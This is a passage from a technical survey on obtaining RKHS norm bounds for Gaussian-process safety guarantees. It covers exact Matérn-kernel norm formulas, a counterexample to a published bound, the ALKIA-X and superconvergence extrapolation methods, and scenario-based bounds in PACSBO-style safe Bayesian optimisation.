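The exponential kernel k(x, x′) = exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ) is the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. In one dimension its order is m = 1, so only the first derivative matters. On an interval [a, b], the norm has an exact formula with no unknown constants:

‖f‖² = (f(a)² + f(b)²)/2 + (1/(2ℓ)) ∫ f² dx + (ℓ/2) ∫ f′² dx.

The formula can be checked by replacing each square on the right-hand side with the corresponding product of f and g, which gives an inner product ⟨f, g⟩. For g = k(·, x), the slope of g is g/ℓ to the left of x and −g/ℓ to the right. Integrating the last term by parts on each side of x then gives f(x) minus terms that cancel the first two terms of the formula. So ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = f(x), which is the reproducing property. Only one inner product can have this property for a given kernel, so the formula is correct.

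For f(x) = x on [−1, 1] with ℓ = 1, the three terms are 1, 1/3 and 1. The squared norm is 7/3 and the norm is about 1.5275.

Now suppose the user knows only that |f| ≤ M and |f′| ≤ L on the whole interval. Replacing each term by its largest possible value gives

B² = M² + (b − a)·(M²/(2ℓ) + ℓL²/2).

With M = L = ℓ = 1 on [−1, 1], B is √3, or about 1.73. We can't lower this bound without knowing more about f, because a fine sawtooth that stays just below 1 and has slopes of ±1 satisfies both limits, and its norm can be arbitrarily close to √3. B also depends on the kernel. With ℓ = 0.1 or ℓ = 10, the same limits on f give B ≈ 3.3.

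A user of this kernel doesn't need to assume separately that f lies in the RKHS, because every function with a bounded slope on the interval does. The stated slope limit, L = 1, also rules out the steep unseen dip from the previous section, so the user doesn't have to exclude it by choosing B.

If a slope limit counts as realistic knowledge, this case is an exception to the conclusion of Fiedler and colleagues, who themselves argue that practitioners can interpret such a limit and relate it to what they know about a system. But the user must trust M and L instead of B, and no finite set of measurements can confirm L either. Converting L into a norm bound also loses information. With the single measurement f(0) = 1 and a safety threshold of 0, the bound B = √3 certifies inputs as safe up to a distance of 0.20 from 0, while using L = 1 directly certifies them up to a distance of 1.

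### Smoother kernels need higher derivatives

Kernels in practical use are usually smoother than the exponential kernel. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, let c = √3/ℓ. The squared norm on [a, b] is then the sum of

- (f(a)² + f(b)²)/2 + (f′(a)² + f′(b)²)/(2c²),
- (f(b)f′(b) − f(a)f′(a))/(2c), and
- (1/(4c³)) ∫ (f″² + 2c²f′² + c⁴f²) dx.

The second derivative f″ now appears, so limits on height and slope no longer bound the norm. For example, |x| and x have the same norm on [−1, 1] with the exponential kernel, because its norm formula contains only squares of f and f′. With the smoother kernel, x has a norm of about 1.67 when ℓ = 1, but |x| isn't in the RKHS because of its kink at zero.

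Rounding off the kink makes the norm finite. If the slope changes evenly from −1 to 1 over a width w, the norm is about 2.2 for w = 0.1, 4.7 for w = 0.01 and 14 for w = 0.001. These three functions are almost impossible to tell apart on a plot. A motor that reaches its torque limit could produce such a bend, and to calculate the bound, a user would have to know how sharp the bend is before the first measurement.

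A limit C on |f″| gives a valid B, but often a very large one. With M = L = ℓ = 1 on [−1, 1], B² ≈ 3.35 + 0.096C². The bend with w = 0.01 has C = 200, which gives B ≈ 62, about 13 times the true norm, because the calculation allows for curvature this strong across the whole interval when it occurs only in a small part. A bound this loose can stop SafeOpt from exploring, as in the experiments with B = 20. For the still smoother Matérn kernel that *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) analyses on [0, 1], the norm also involves third derivatives.

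The squared exponential kernel involves every derivative. Expanding the weight in the Fourier formula as a power series gives, for a function on the whole line,

‖f‖² = (1/(ℓ√(2π))) Σⱼ ((ℓ²/2)ʲ / j!) ∫ (f⁽ʲ⁾)² dx,

where f⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th derivative and j runs from zero to infinity. The RKHS of this kernel is a subspace of every Matérn RKHS, as *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains, so all its functions are infinitely differentiable.

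Even a function that is as smooth as possible can have an infinite norm. Constants and straight lines, for example, lie outside the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel on any interval. The squared norm of f on an interval is Σₙ n!·ℓ²ⁿ·cₙ², where the cₙ are the coefficients of the power series of f(x)·exp(x²/(2ℓ²)). For the constant function f = 1, the non-zero terms are 1, 1/2, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, which shrink so slowly that the sum is infinite. For f(x) = x, the terms grow.

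Fiedler and colleagues used the basis functions behind this series to construct their test functions with a norm of exactly 10. Building a function with a chosen norm this way is easy, but calculating the norm of an unknown function requires all of its coefficients.

### More inputs

Additional inputs also raise the order of the derivatives. For example, the norm formula for a product of d exponential kernels, one for each input, applies the one-dimensional formula to each input in turn, so it contains every mixed derivative that differentiates at most once with respect to each input. For two inputs, these are f, ∂f/∂x₁, ∂f/∂x₂ and ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂.

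If ℓ = 1, each input ranges from −1 to 1, and none of these quantities exceeds 1 in size, then B = 3^(d/2), which is 3 for two inputs and 27 for six. With six inputs, the user has to bound 64 quantities, including a sixth derivative. Bounding the slopes is not enough even for two inputs. The function |x₁ + x₂| has bounded slopes but an infinite norm, because its kink runs diagonally across the square.

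For an ordinary Matérn kernel, the order ν + d/2 rises by one for every two inputs added. With five controller parameters and ν = 3/2, the user needs derivatives up to order four, or 126 separate quantities counting f itself. Choosing a rougher kernel doesn't avoid this growth, because a Sobolev space in d dimensions is an RKHS only if its order is greater than d/2. Otherwise, the space includes functions that are infinite at a point, so the norm cannot limit the function's value there.

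### Constants without numbers

If the user does have limits on all the necessary derivatives, these limits bound the Sobolev norm, and the RKHS norm is at most a constant times the Sobolev norm. However, theorems usually state only that this constant exists. For example, *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) proves that functions generated by certain parametric models have a bounded Matérn norm. The bound contains a factor C_k from the equivalence of the Matérn and Sobolev norms, and the proof shows only that C_k is positive. This is enough for a theorem about how quickly an algorithm improves, but a safe algorithm needs the bound's numerical value to compute β.

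The constant can be calculated in some cases. In *The Limits of Experimental Design*, Cytrynbaum (2026) derives the exact norm for a Matérn kernel on all of d-dimensional space. On a bounded domain, the user must also extend f beyond the boundary without increasing its derivatives too much, and the size of the increase depends on the shape of the domain.

A known constant can also be too crude to be useful. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 and ℓ = 0.1 on the whole line, the squared norm is about 4.3 times the integral of f², plus 0.029 times that of f′², plus 0.000048 times that of f″². If the user knows only that the three integrals add up to 1, the norm could be anywhere from 0.007 to 2.1, a factor of 300, and a safe B has to be at the upper end. Separate limits on the three integrals would narrow this range, but to use them the user needs the exact weights, not just the fact that the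 norms are equivalent.

### A published formula that fails

Jackson, Laurenti and two colleagues, who work on verifying control systems, claim to have solved this problem. They assumed that B was available in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2020), then set out to derive it in a follow-up paper, *Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. Their method learns how a system moves from one state to the next, divides the states into cells, and uses the GP error bound to calculate a range for the probability of moving between each pair of cells. Software then labels each cell according to whether a system starting there is guaranteed to meet a specification, guaranteed not to, or neither. If B is too small, these ranges can exclude the true probabilities, and the software can certify an unsafe cell.

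Proposition 2 of the paper states that, on a domain X,

‖f‖ ≤ sup |f(x)| / √(inf k(x, x′)),

where sup is the largest value over X and inf is the smallest kernel value over all pairs of inputs in X. If this were true, a user would need to know only the largest size of f. To obtain that, the paper suggests a Lipschitz constant, which limits how far f can rise from a known value. The formula then uses no further information about slope.

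The proof in the preprint starts from a correct condition, which the previous section described: the norm of f is at most c exactly when c²k(x, x′) − f(x)f(x′) is itself a kernel. This means that the double sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ (c²k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − f(xᵢ)f(xⱼ)) bᵢ bⱼ

must not be negative for any inputs and any numbers b₁, …, bₙ. The proof then chooses c large enough to make every bracket non-negative. But the numbers bᵢ can have different signs, so non-negative brackets don't guarantee a non-negative sum. With two inputs, brackets of 1 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere, and b = (1, −1), the sum is 1 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −2.

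An example with two inputs shows that the proposition itself is false, not just its proof. Let f be +1 at one input and −1 at the other, let k(x, x) = 1, and let ρ be the kernel value between the two inputs. The formula for the minimum-norm interpolant gives

‖f‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y = 2/(1 − ρ).

If the domain consists of just these two inputs and ρ is positive, the proposition limits the squared norm to 1/ρ.

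| Kernel value ρ | Limit from the proposition | True norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 4.47 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 14.14 |

The proposition fails whenever ρ is above 1/3. As the inputs move closer together, the function has to fall more steeply between them and its norm grows to infinity, while the proposed bound shrinks towards 1.

The proposition also fails on larger domains. With the exponential kernel on [−1, 1] and ℓ = 1, the smallest kernel value is e⁻², so the proposition implies that no function with |f| ≤ 1 has a norm above e, about 2.72. But the exact formula gives a norm of about 7.3 for sin(10x) and 71 for sin(100x). The norm can therefore grow without limit while the largest value of |f| and the smallest kernel value stay fixed, so no formula that uses only these two numbers can be a valid bound.

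The squared exponential kernel, which the paper uses, has the same problem. Its RKHS contains functions that never exceed 1 in absolute value but take the values +1 and −1 at inputs 0.1ℓ apart, and any function that takes those values has a norm of at least 20.

The proposition has not been corrected. The preprint appeared in December 2021, and its record shows a revision in July 2024 but no correction notice. The final version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2025, states the proposition unchanged. It also criticises other work for using ad hoc constants that invalidate the guarantees, and claims "hard guarantees" for its own method.

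The journal version does correct two nearby errors. The preprint's formula for β multiplied B by the noise level R. At the noise standard deviation used in the experiments, 0.01, this made the norm's contribution about 100 times too small. The preprint's limit on the size of f also left out its value at a reference point, which the journal version adds.

Even a correct formula couldn't give a valid bound for most of the systems in the preprint's case studies. These systems are linear, and the case studies use a squared exponential kernel on a square. The RKHS of this kernel doesn't contain linear functions, so no finite B is valid for them. The preprint calls the RKHS assumption "not overly restrictive" because the space is dense in the continuous functions, which means that it contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. But if a continuous function lies outside the RKHS,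 the norms of these approximations grow without limit as they get closer to it.

Neither problem shows up in the experiments. For one linear system, the results got closer to those calculated from the true dynamics as the number of data points rose from 100 to 2,000. Agreement on one system can't validate the bound, because an error band can contain a function even when its B is wrong.

*Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (2024), a later paper on certifying safety, bases its norm bounds on results that Hashimoto and colleagues published in 2022 and increases them as a precaution. In empirical checks, the error bands held in every case tested, but researchers can run these checks only on systems whose true dynamics they already know.

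## Can the norm be extrapolated from noise-free samples?

Extrapolation can estimate an RKHS norm to within a fraction of a percent if the function has no detail finer than the sampling grid, but it cannot show that this condition holds. All the methods compute minimum-norm interpolants from more and more exact samples, record how the norms rise, and predict where the rise will stop.

### Waiting for the norm to level off

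The simplest approach is to keep sampling until the interpolant's norm stops rising, and then add a margin. Scharnhorst and colleagues tried their norm estimate on the function they had built from 25 bumps and on a simulated chemical reactor. For the reactor, they wanted to certify that a planned sequence of control actions would keep two concentrations within limits. They chose the kernel's length scales using 400 samples, estimated the norms from the same samples, and increased the estimates "to account for possible unseen complexity". For predictions eight steps ahead, the unknown function has ten inputs: two starting concentrations and eight control actions. A grid with only two points per input would need 1,024 samples, so 400 samples are weak evidence that the norm has levelled off.

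Hashimoto and colleagues used a similar estimate in 2022 for controllers that learn part of a system's dynamics from data. In *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (2023), Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues report checking by hand whether the norm had converged.

When the norms seem to stop rising, the amount still missing depends on how fast they converge. Let h be the fill distance, the largest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample. Suppose that the missing part of the squared norm is proportional to h^β, and that each round of sampling halves h. The missing part is then 1/(2^β − 1) times the latest increase, which is a third of the increase if β = 2, equal to it if β = 1, and about 14 times as large if β = 0.1. A user who stops when an increase falls below 1% of the squared norm may therefore be missing about 0.3% if β = 2, or 14% if β =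 0.1. The user needs to know β to estimate the norm from a slowing rise.

### ALKIA-X

Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues replaced the manual check with a formula in their algorithm, ALKIA-X (Adaptive and Localized Kernel Interpolation Algorithm with eXtrapolated RKHS norm). The preprint appeared in 2023 and the journal version in 2025.

ALKIA-X was designed to copy a model predictive controller. At every time step, such a controller predicts how the system will behave, solves an optimisation problem and applies the resulting control input. The optimisation is often too slow for fast systems or cheap hardware, so an engineer can instead solve it in advance for many states and interpolate between the solutions. If the original controller tolerates input errors of up to ε, and the interpolant always stays within ε of the original controller's input, the original's guarantees of stability and constraint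 satisfaction also hold for the copy.

The unknown function f is then the map from the system's state to the control input. A computer can evaluate it at any state, with no measurement noise and no risk to the real system. This makes the task much easier than safe Bayesian optimisation, where each evaluation is a physical experiment.

With the settings used for their first test, ALKIA-X works as follows.

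1. It starts with the whole domain, scaled to a cube, and sets the kernel's length scale to the cube's edge length.
2. It evaluates f on a grid with 5 points per side and on a finer one with 9, and subtracts the average value on the coarse grid.
3. It computes the norms of the two interpolants and adds about ε/9.5 to each. The results are N₅ and N₉.
4. It estimates the norm bound as Γ = N₅·(N₉/N₅)^2.25.
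5. It calculates how fine the grid must be for P(x)·Γ to be at most ε at the centre of every grid cell, using only the samples at the cell's corners.
6. If this takes more than 33 points per side, it splits the cube into smaller cubes with half the edge length and repeats the procedure in each.

The formula in the fourth step comes from the curve Γ·exp(−τ/m), where m is the number of grid points per side. The algorithm chooses Γ and τ so that the curve passes exactly through N₅ and N₉. If N₅ = 2 and N₉ = 2.2, for example, Γ is about 2.48. An exact fit to two values is always possible, so it isn't evidence that the curve has the right shape. In an illustration with the sum of a sine and a cosine, the curve also followed the norms on finer grids well. Since 1/m is roughly proportional to the grid spacing, the formula in effect assumes β = 1.

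Tokmak and colleagues prove that the final error is at most ε everywhere, assuming that Γ is at least as large as the true norm in every cube, that f belongs to the RKHS, and that the power function of a cell is largest at its centre. They call the extrapolation "only a heuristic" and say that the assumption about Γ may sometimes fail.

ALKIA-X can fail on a function as simple as sin(8πx₁) on the unit square. This function is zero at every point of both grids, so both interpolants are zero and Γ is only about ε/9.5. ALKIA-X therefore accepts the square without taking more samples and returns zero everywhere, although the true error reaches 1 however small ε is.

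In the test, Tokmak and colleagues copied a controller for a stirred tank reactor with two state variables, setting ε = 0.0051. ALKIA-X used 1.56 million samples, split the domain into 1,996 cubes and took about 10 hours. The copy computes each control input in 44 microseconds. An earlier neural-network copy of the same controller took 3,000 microseconds per input and about 500 hours to prepare, though on different hardware. Across 90,000 evenly spaced states, the largest error between the ALKIA-X copy and the original was 0.00246, about half of ε.

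Their second controller was for a plasma device with three state variables, which delivers a controlled dose of heat to a surface. ALKIA-X reduced the time per control input from 507 milliseconds to 96 microseconds, using 33 megabytes of stored samples. To save memory, they split each cube at most once and aimed for the best accuracy within that limit, so this copy is not guaranteed to meet an ε chosen in advance. In one simulated treatment, its largest error was about 0.003.

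These errors are small, but the norm assumption may still be false. Model predictive controllers for linear systems are made of flat pieces joined at kinks. Controllers for nonlinear systems usually have kinks too, at states where a limit on the control input takes effect, and the reactor's input has such limits. If a function of two inputs has a kink along a line, its norm is infinite for the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 that Tokmak and colleagues used, and even for the rougher exponential kernel, so no finite Γ is valid in any cube that the kink crosses. The copy can be accurate there, because a continuous function varies little within a small enough cell, but the proof doesn't cover those cubes.

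### Why the missing norm can shrink at a steady rate

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, posted May 2026) derives the shape of the curve from a theorem and estimates β from the samples. The theorem assumes f is somewhat smoother than RKHS membership requires.

Mercer's series for the squared norm, Σⱼ wⱼ²/λⱼ, shows why. A function is in the RKHS whenever this sum is finite, so the terms may shrink very slowly. If they equal 1/j², the remainder after n terms is about 1/n, so doubling n halves it. If they equal 1/(j·(ln j)²) for j ≥ 2, the sum is still finite, but the remainder is about 1/ln n, so halving it requires squaring n, for example from 100 to 10,000.

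A power space excludes such slow cases. For a smoothness number ϑ, it contains the functions for which

Σⱼ wⱼ² / λⱼ^ϑ

is finite. With ϑ = 1, this is the RKHS itself. A larger ϑ requires the coefficients wⱼ to shrink faster.

For ϑ = 2, the convergence rate follows in a few steps. Let e = f − s be the interpolation error, with coefficients eⱼ. The missing part of the squared norm is ‖f‖² − ‖s‖² = ‖e‖². Since e is orthogonal to s, ‖e‖² also equals ⟨e, f⟩, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

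‖e‖² = Σⱼ eⱼ wⱼ/λⱼ ≤ √(Σⱼ eⱼ²) · √(Σⱼ wⱼ²/λⱼ²).

The first root measures the average size of the error over the domain. For a kernel whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of order τ, a standard result limits this root to C·h^τ·‖e‖ on fine enough grids, where C is a constant. Dividing both sides by ‖e‖ leaves

‖e‖ ≤ C·h^τ · √(Σⱼ wⱼ²/λⱼ²).

For ϑ between 1 and 2, a similar argument replaces h^τ with h^((ϑ−1)τ). The missing part of the squared norm is therefore at most a constant times h^β, with

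β = 2(ϑ − 1)τ.

At ϑ = 1 the exponent is zero, so the theorem gives no rate. For ϑ > 1, the interpolants converge faster than is guaranteed for a general function in the RKHS, which is called superconvergence.

If the user knew the constant in front of h^β, the theorem would give a rigorous norm bound. But the constant contains the norm of f in the power space, and a bound on that norm would already bound the RKHS norm without any samples, because the eigenvalues λⱼ have a largest value. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler instead fit the constant and the exponent to the samples. Their fit treats the missing norm as proportional to h^β, although the theorem only bounds it from above.

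Many smooth functions have β close to 1 because they don't meet the conditions that a higher β requires at the edges of the domain. For the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1 on [−1, 1], τ is 1, and ϑ = 2 requires f′ = f at the left end and f′ = −f at the right end. If a smooth function breaks either condition, ϑ can't exceed 1.5, which limits β to about 1. The function (x² − 1)² meets both conditions because it and its slope are zero at the ends. For this function, the theorem gives β = 2, and the fitted value in the paper's tests was 2.13.

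### The two algorithms

Both algorithms start with nested grids, which means that each grid contains all the points of the one before. Algorithm 1 computes the norm of the interpolant on every grid, fits the curve

c − c′·h^β

to these norms, and returns c, the value the curve approaches as h shrinks to zero.

Algorithm 2 aims for an upper bound. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the interpolants on successive grids. Because the grids are nested, the differences between successive interpolants are orthogonal to each other and to s₀. If the grids eventually fill the domain,

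‖f‖² = ‖s₀‖² + ‖s₁ − s₀‖² + ‖s₂ − s₁‖² + …

The algorithm fits a curve c₂·h^(β₂) to the norms of the differences it can compute, where β₂ should be about half of β. If each new grid multiplies the fill distance by the same factor ρ, the squared differences on the fitted curve form a geometric series. The algorithm adds up the whole series, including the grids that nobody has sampled:

B² = ‖s₀‖² + c₂²·h₀^(2β₂) / (1 − ρ^(2β₂)).

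Here h₀ is the fill distance of the first grid.

Extrapolation can work well in a simple case. Let f = 1 on [−1, 1] with the exponential kernel and ℓ = 1, so that the exact squared norm is 2. Sampling at the midpoints of 3, 9 and then 27 equal cells gives interpolants with squared norms of 1.6430, 1.8853 and 1.9625. The second increase, 0.0773, is 0.319 times the first, 0.2422. If later increases keep shrinking by the same factor, they add another 0.0362, for a total of 1.9987.

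The extrapolation removes about 97% of the gap that remained after 27 samples, but the result is slightly below 2, so it isn't an upper bound. It falls short because the ratio between successive increases rises towards 1/3 on finer grids, which makes the later increases a little larger than the fit predicts. With more grids, the fitted curve usually runs between the data points rather than above them all, so the extrapolated sum still isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound.

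### Results on functions with known norms

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler tested both algorithms on six functions of one input, with up to 513 samples, and three functions of two inputs, with up to 81² = 6,561. They used Matérn kernels with ν = 1/2, 3/2 and 5/2. For functions of one input they could calculate the true norms, and 16 combinations of function and kernel have a finite one. Five of them are:

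| Function | ν | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1/2 | 1.59172 | 1.59188 | 1.59164 |
| sin(2πx) | 1/2 | 4.49859 | 4.49873 | 4.49880 |
| sin(2πx) | 3/2 | 21.18989 | 21.28833 | 21.19207 |
| sin(2πx) | 5/2 | 64.73353 | 65.03068 | 64.68946 |
| (x² − 1)² | 5/2 | 7.30864 | 7.31385 | 7.30122 |

Across all 16 combinations, Algorithm 1's estimates were within about 0.1% of the true norm and Algorithm 2's within about 0.5%. Algorithm 1's estimates were too low in three cases.

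According to the May 2026 preprint, Algorithm 2 always provides an upper bound, but the table contains a counterexample. For sin(2πx) with ν = 1/2, Algorithm 2 gives 4.49873, while the true norm is 4.49880. The exact formula for the exponential kernel gives √(1/2 + 2π²), which matches the larger number. The shortfall is about 0.002%, and a margin of 1% would cover it. But it shows that even for a smooth function with hundreds of samples per unit of length, Algorithm 2 gives an estimate that is usually high, not a guaranteed upper bound.

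The remaining two combinations pair the absolute value of x with the smoother kernels. This function has infinite norm under both kernels, and the table gives no estimate for either combination.

One of the six functions provides a direct test of the theory. It is the average of the ν = 3/2 kernel over the interval, which guarantees ϑ = 2 for that kernel. Since τ is 2, the theorem gives β = 4. The fitted exponent was 4.46, and both algorithms matched the true norm of 1.83121 to within 0.00001. With the exponential kernel, the same function violates the conditions at the ends of the interval, and the fitted exponent fell to 1.03.

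The preprint lists no true norms for the functions of two inputs. The two algorithms agree to within about 3%, but this is weak evidence that either is right, since both extrapolate from the same samples. Any detail that the grid misses affects them equally.

### The reactor controller again

The paper also returns to the reactor controller from the ALKIA-X tests. It uses the exponential kernel, because the controller's map doesn't look very smooth, with a length scale of 0.2. Algorithm 1 estimates the norm at 45.96. The paper then interpolates the map from 50 random samples and checks, on a grid of 100² points, whether the error exceeds 45.96·P(x). It finds no violation and concludes that the estimate is reliable.

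This check would also pass with many norm bounds that are far too small, because the error bound has to cover the worst function with a given norm, and most functions stay well inside it. For example, if sin(2πx) is interpolated from samples at nine evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, using the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, the error is at most 0.62·P(x) throughout the interval. Any norm bound above 0.62 therefore passes the check, although the true norm is 4.50. The preprint also plots error bands for two of the test functions, each interpolated from four samples, and the bands contain the functions everywhere. That check has the same weakness. For the functions of one input, the comparison with the true norms makes up for it, but for the reactor there is no true norm to compare with.

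If the controller's map has kinks along curves, its true norm is infinite with this kernel as well. The interpolant's norm would diverge slowly, with each halving of the fill distance adding about the same amount to the squared norm. This is hard to distinguish from slow convergence using only a few grids. An estimate of 45.96 would then describe how large the interpolant's norm gets on practical grids, not the norm of the map.

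### A spike between the grid points

Both algorithms depend only on the sampled values, so nothing between the samples can affect their output. For example, the function x² on [−1, 1] has norm 1.59 under the exponential kernel with ℓ = 1. If it is sampled at 513 evenly spaced points, neighbouring samples are 1/256 apart. A dip of depth 1 between two of them, like the one in the earlier example, leaves the sampled values unchanged but adds 1/tanh(1/512), or about 512, to the squared norm, which raises the norm to about 22.7.

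The values stay the same at all 513 points, and therefore on every coarser grid inside them. So both algorithms still return about 1.59, and the fit looks as good as before. A user who rounds this up to B = 1.6 and applies the error bound concludes that the interpolant is off by less than 0.01 in the middle of the gap, where the true error is 1.

The function with the dip satisfies the theorem's smoothness condition. It has kinks but no jumps, so it belongs to the same power spaces as the absolute value of x, up to ϑ = 1.5. Its missing norm shrinks in proportion to h only once the samples are closer together than the dip is wide. Halving the grid spacing again would place a sample at the bottom of this dip and reveal it, but a narrower dip could still lie between the points of the finer grid.

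So the user must assume, without being able to check, that the samples are already dense enough for the power law to hold. This assumption resembles self-similarity but is harder to quantify. Bull's condition has an explicit parameter, η, but the 2026 algorithms leave implicit how far the missing norm may depart from the fitted curve on unsampled grids.

Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler acknowledge that on finitely many samples their algorithms are "to some extent heuristic, though still theoretically grounded". They compare this to how statisticians routinely use the normal distribution for finite samples, even though the central limit theorem is exact only as the sample size goes to infinity.

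The comparison is fair, and both methods also fail in similar ways. Consider a gamble that loses 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and otherwise pays nothing. The average loss per round is 0.1, but there is about a 95% chance that 513 rounds contain no loss. A confidence interval based on the normal distribution would then put the average loss at exactly zero. Statisticians can limit such errors with the Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the error of the normal approximation for a given sample size, if they know enough about how heavy the distribution's tails are. For norm estimation, a bound on the norm of f in the power space would play this role, but a user without an RKHS norm bound is unlikely to have one.

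### Where the method can be used

The 2026 algorithms require exact function values. With noise, the interpolants' norms keep growing as the grid gets finer, so there is no limit to extrapolate to. The paper leaves noisy data to future work.

They also need access to the whole domain, which is possible when copying a controller but not in safe Bayesian optimisation. Samples from the safe part of the domain can at best give the norm of f on that part, which may be much smaller than its norm on the whole domain. If f falls steeply just beyond the safe part, the estimate will be too low, and an algorithm that relies on it will extend the safe set too far in that direction.

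The number of samples needed also limits the method. A grid with 81 points per side has 6,561 points for two inputs but about 3.5 billion for five. The authors say their method is restricted to low-dimensional domains for now, and they are working on a version that picks sample points one at a time instead of filling a grid.

The theory covers only kernels of finite smoothness, such as the Matérn family. With a squared exponential kernel, interpolation errors can shrink faster than any power of h, so a curve of the form c − c′·h^β has the wrong shape. The theory therefore excludes the kernel that Fiedler and colleagues used for most of their SafeOpt experiments and that Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues used to verify control systems. A user can switch to a Matérn kernel, but the estimate then applies only to that kernel.

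## Can randomly generated functions supply a bound with a stated probability?

Randomly generated functions can supply a bound with a stated probability, but that probability is for functions drawn from a distribution the user chooses, and it applies to the real system only if the system's function behaves like a draw from that distribution. The method generates many random functions that fit the measurements, calculates their RKHS norms, and takes the bound B from the upper part of those norms. Unlike extrapolation, it needs neither exact function values nor a grid over the whole domain, so it can run inside a safe optimisation algorithm.

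### PACSBO

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, were the first to build this idea into safe Bayesian optimisation. Their algorithm starts with a guess from a small neural network. After each measurement, the network receives the norm of the GP's posterior mean and the reciprocal of the posterior variance integrated over the domain, which grows as the samples get denser. They train the network on random functions with known norms.

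The algorithm then tests the guess against q random functions that fit the measurements. It accepts B if

B ≥ (average norm of the q functions) + D·√(ln(2/δ)/(2q)),

where D is the difference between the largest and smallest norms such functions can have, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. If the guess is too low, the algorithm generates more functions and eventually multiplies the guess by a safety factor. In an example with a true norm of 1 and 5,000 random functions, B had to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

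The second term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and ensures only that B is at least the average norm over all the random functions the generator could produce. Tokmak and colleagues then assume that the norm of the unknown function f is no larger than this average. This is a strong assumption. If f were one of the random functions and their norms were spread symmetrically, its norm would exceed the average half the time. Generating more functions doesn't help, because it only estimates the average more precisely. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, especially if f has a very large norm, there are few measurements, and the random functions have small coefficients. They leave a proof of safety to future work.

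### Taking the bound from the sorted norms

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak and colleagues use the upper end of the sorted norms instead of the average and add a safety proof. After t measurements, their algorithm calculates B as follows.

1. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, estimates the norm from the same two quantities as before. This estimate can only raise B, and the guarantee doesn't depend on it.
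2. The algorithm generates m random functions, each a sum of N bumps, with N much larger than t. The first t bumps sit at the measured inputs, and their coefficients make the function fit the measurements up to noise. The other bumps have random centres, spread uniformly over the domain, and random coefficients between −a and a.
3. It calculates the norm of each function from the double sum for finite sums of bumps, and sorts the norms.
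4. It discards the r largest norms, where r is the largest whole number that satisfies Σᵢ C(m, i)·γⁱ·(1 − γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ. The sum runs from i = 0 to r, and C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m.
5. The largest remaining norm becomes B. If the network's estimate is higher, the algorithm discards fewer norms, or uses the estimate itself if it exceeds them all.

The rest follows SafeOpt, with this B in place of the user's guess.

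### What γ and κ mean

Steps 3 to 5 are an example of the scenario approach, which replaces an uncertain constraint with a finite number of random samples of it. The problem here is to minimize B, and each random function adds the constraint that B must be at least as large as that function's norm. Campi and Garatti (2010), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, proved a theorem for convex problems with any number of variables. It limits the probability that the solution violates a new constraint after the user has discarded some of the sampled ones. With B as the only variable, the theorem's condition reduces to the sum in step 4.

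The proof for one variable can be illustrated with the values Tokmak and colleagues use in their experiments, m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01. Let q be the value that a random norm exceeds with probability 10%. On average, 100 of the 1,000 norms exceed q. If the algorithm discarded the 100 largest norms, B would fall below q about half the time, so it must discard fewer. If it discards the r largest, B is the largest one left, and B falls below q only if at most r norms exceed q. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of this is 0.0099 for r = 78 and 0.0133 for r = 79. Only the first is below κ, so the algorithm discards 78 norms and B is the 79th largest.

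The two parameters limit different risks:

- γ limits the probability that a new function from the same distribution has a norm above B.
- κ limits the probability that the batch of random functions was unlucky, leaving a B that new functions exceed with a probability of more than γ.

*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) shows that the first probability exactly follows a beta distribution across batches, with parameters r + 1 and m − r. For the values above, the mean is 79/1001, or 7.9%, and the standard deviation is 0.9 percentage points. Larger batches reduce this variation, so the share of norms that the algorithm discards can be closer to γ.

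Discarding norms makes B smaller, but the same guarantee is possible without discarding any. Setting B to the largest of only 44 random norms also satisfies γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01. On average, a new norm exceeds that value only 2.2% of the time, so B is usually larger than the guarantee requires. Campi and Garatti illustrate this with a similar one-variable problem that permits a violation of 20%. Keeping all of 15 samples carries the same risk of exceeding 20% as discarding 93 of 552, but the violation is usually much closer to 20% when samples are discarded.

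With these settings, the safety theorem in the 2025 paper guarantees that all queries are safe with probability (1 − γ)(1 − δ), or 89.1%, and confidence 99%. A user might want a much smaller γ for a system where one failure does damage. With γ = 0.01 and the same 1,000 functions, the algorithm can discard only two norms, so B is the third-largest norm.

### What the measurements contribute

The formulas for the minimum-norm interpolant s show how much of B comes from the measurements. Without noise, every random function in step 2 equals s plus a remainder e, which is the random bumps minus their own interpolant. This remainder is zero at all the samples and orthogonal to s, so the squared norm of the random function is ‖s‖² + ‖e‖².

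The measured values affect only ‖s‖, which is the lower bound that the user already had. The size of the remainder depends on where the samples are and on the user's choices of N and a. A random bump with coefficient α and centre x contributes a function of norm |α|·P(x) to the remainder. The coefficients are independent and average zero, and the mean of α² is a²/3. The expected value of ‖e‖² is therefore

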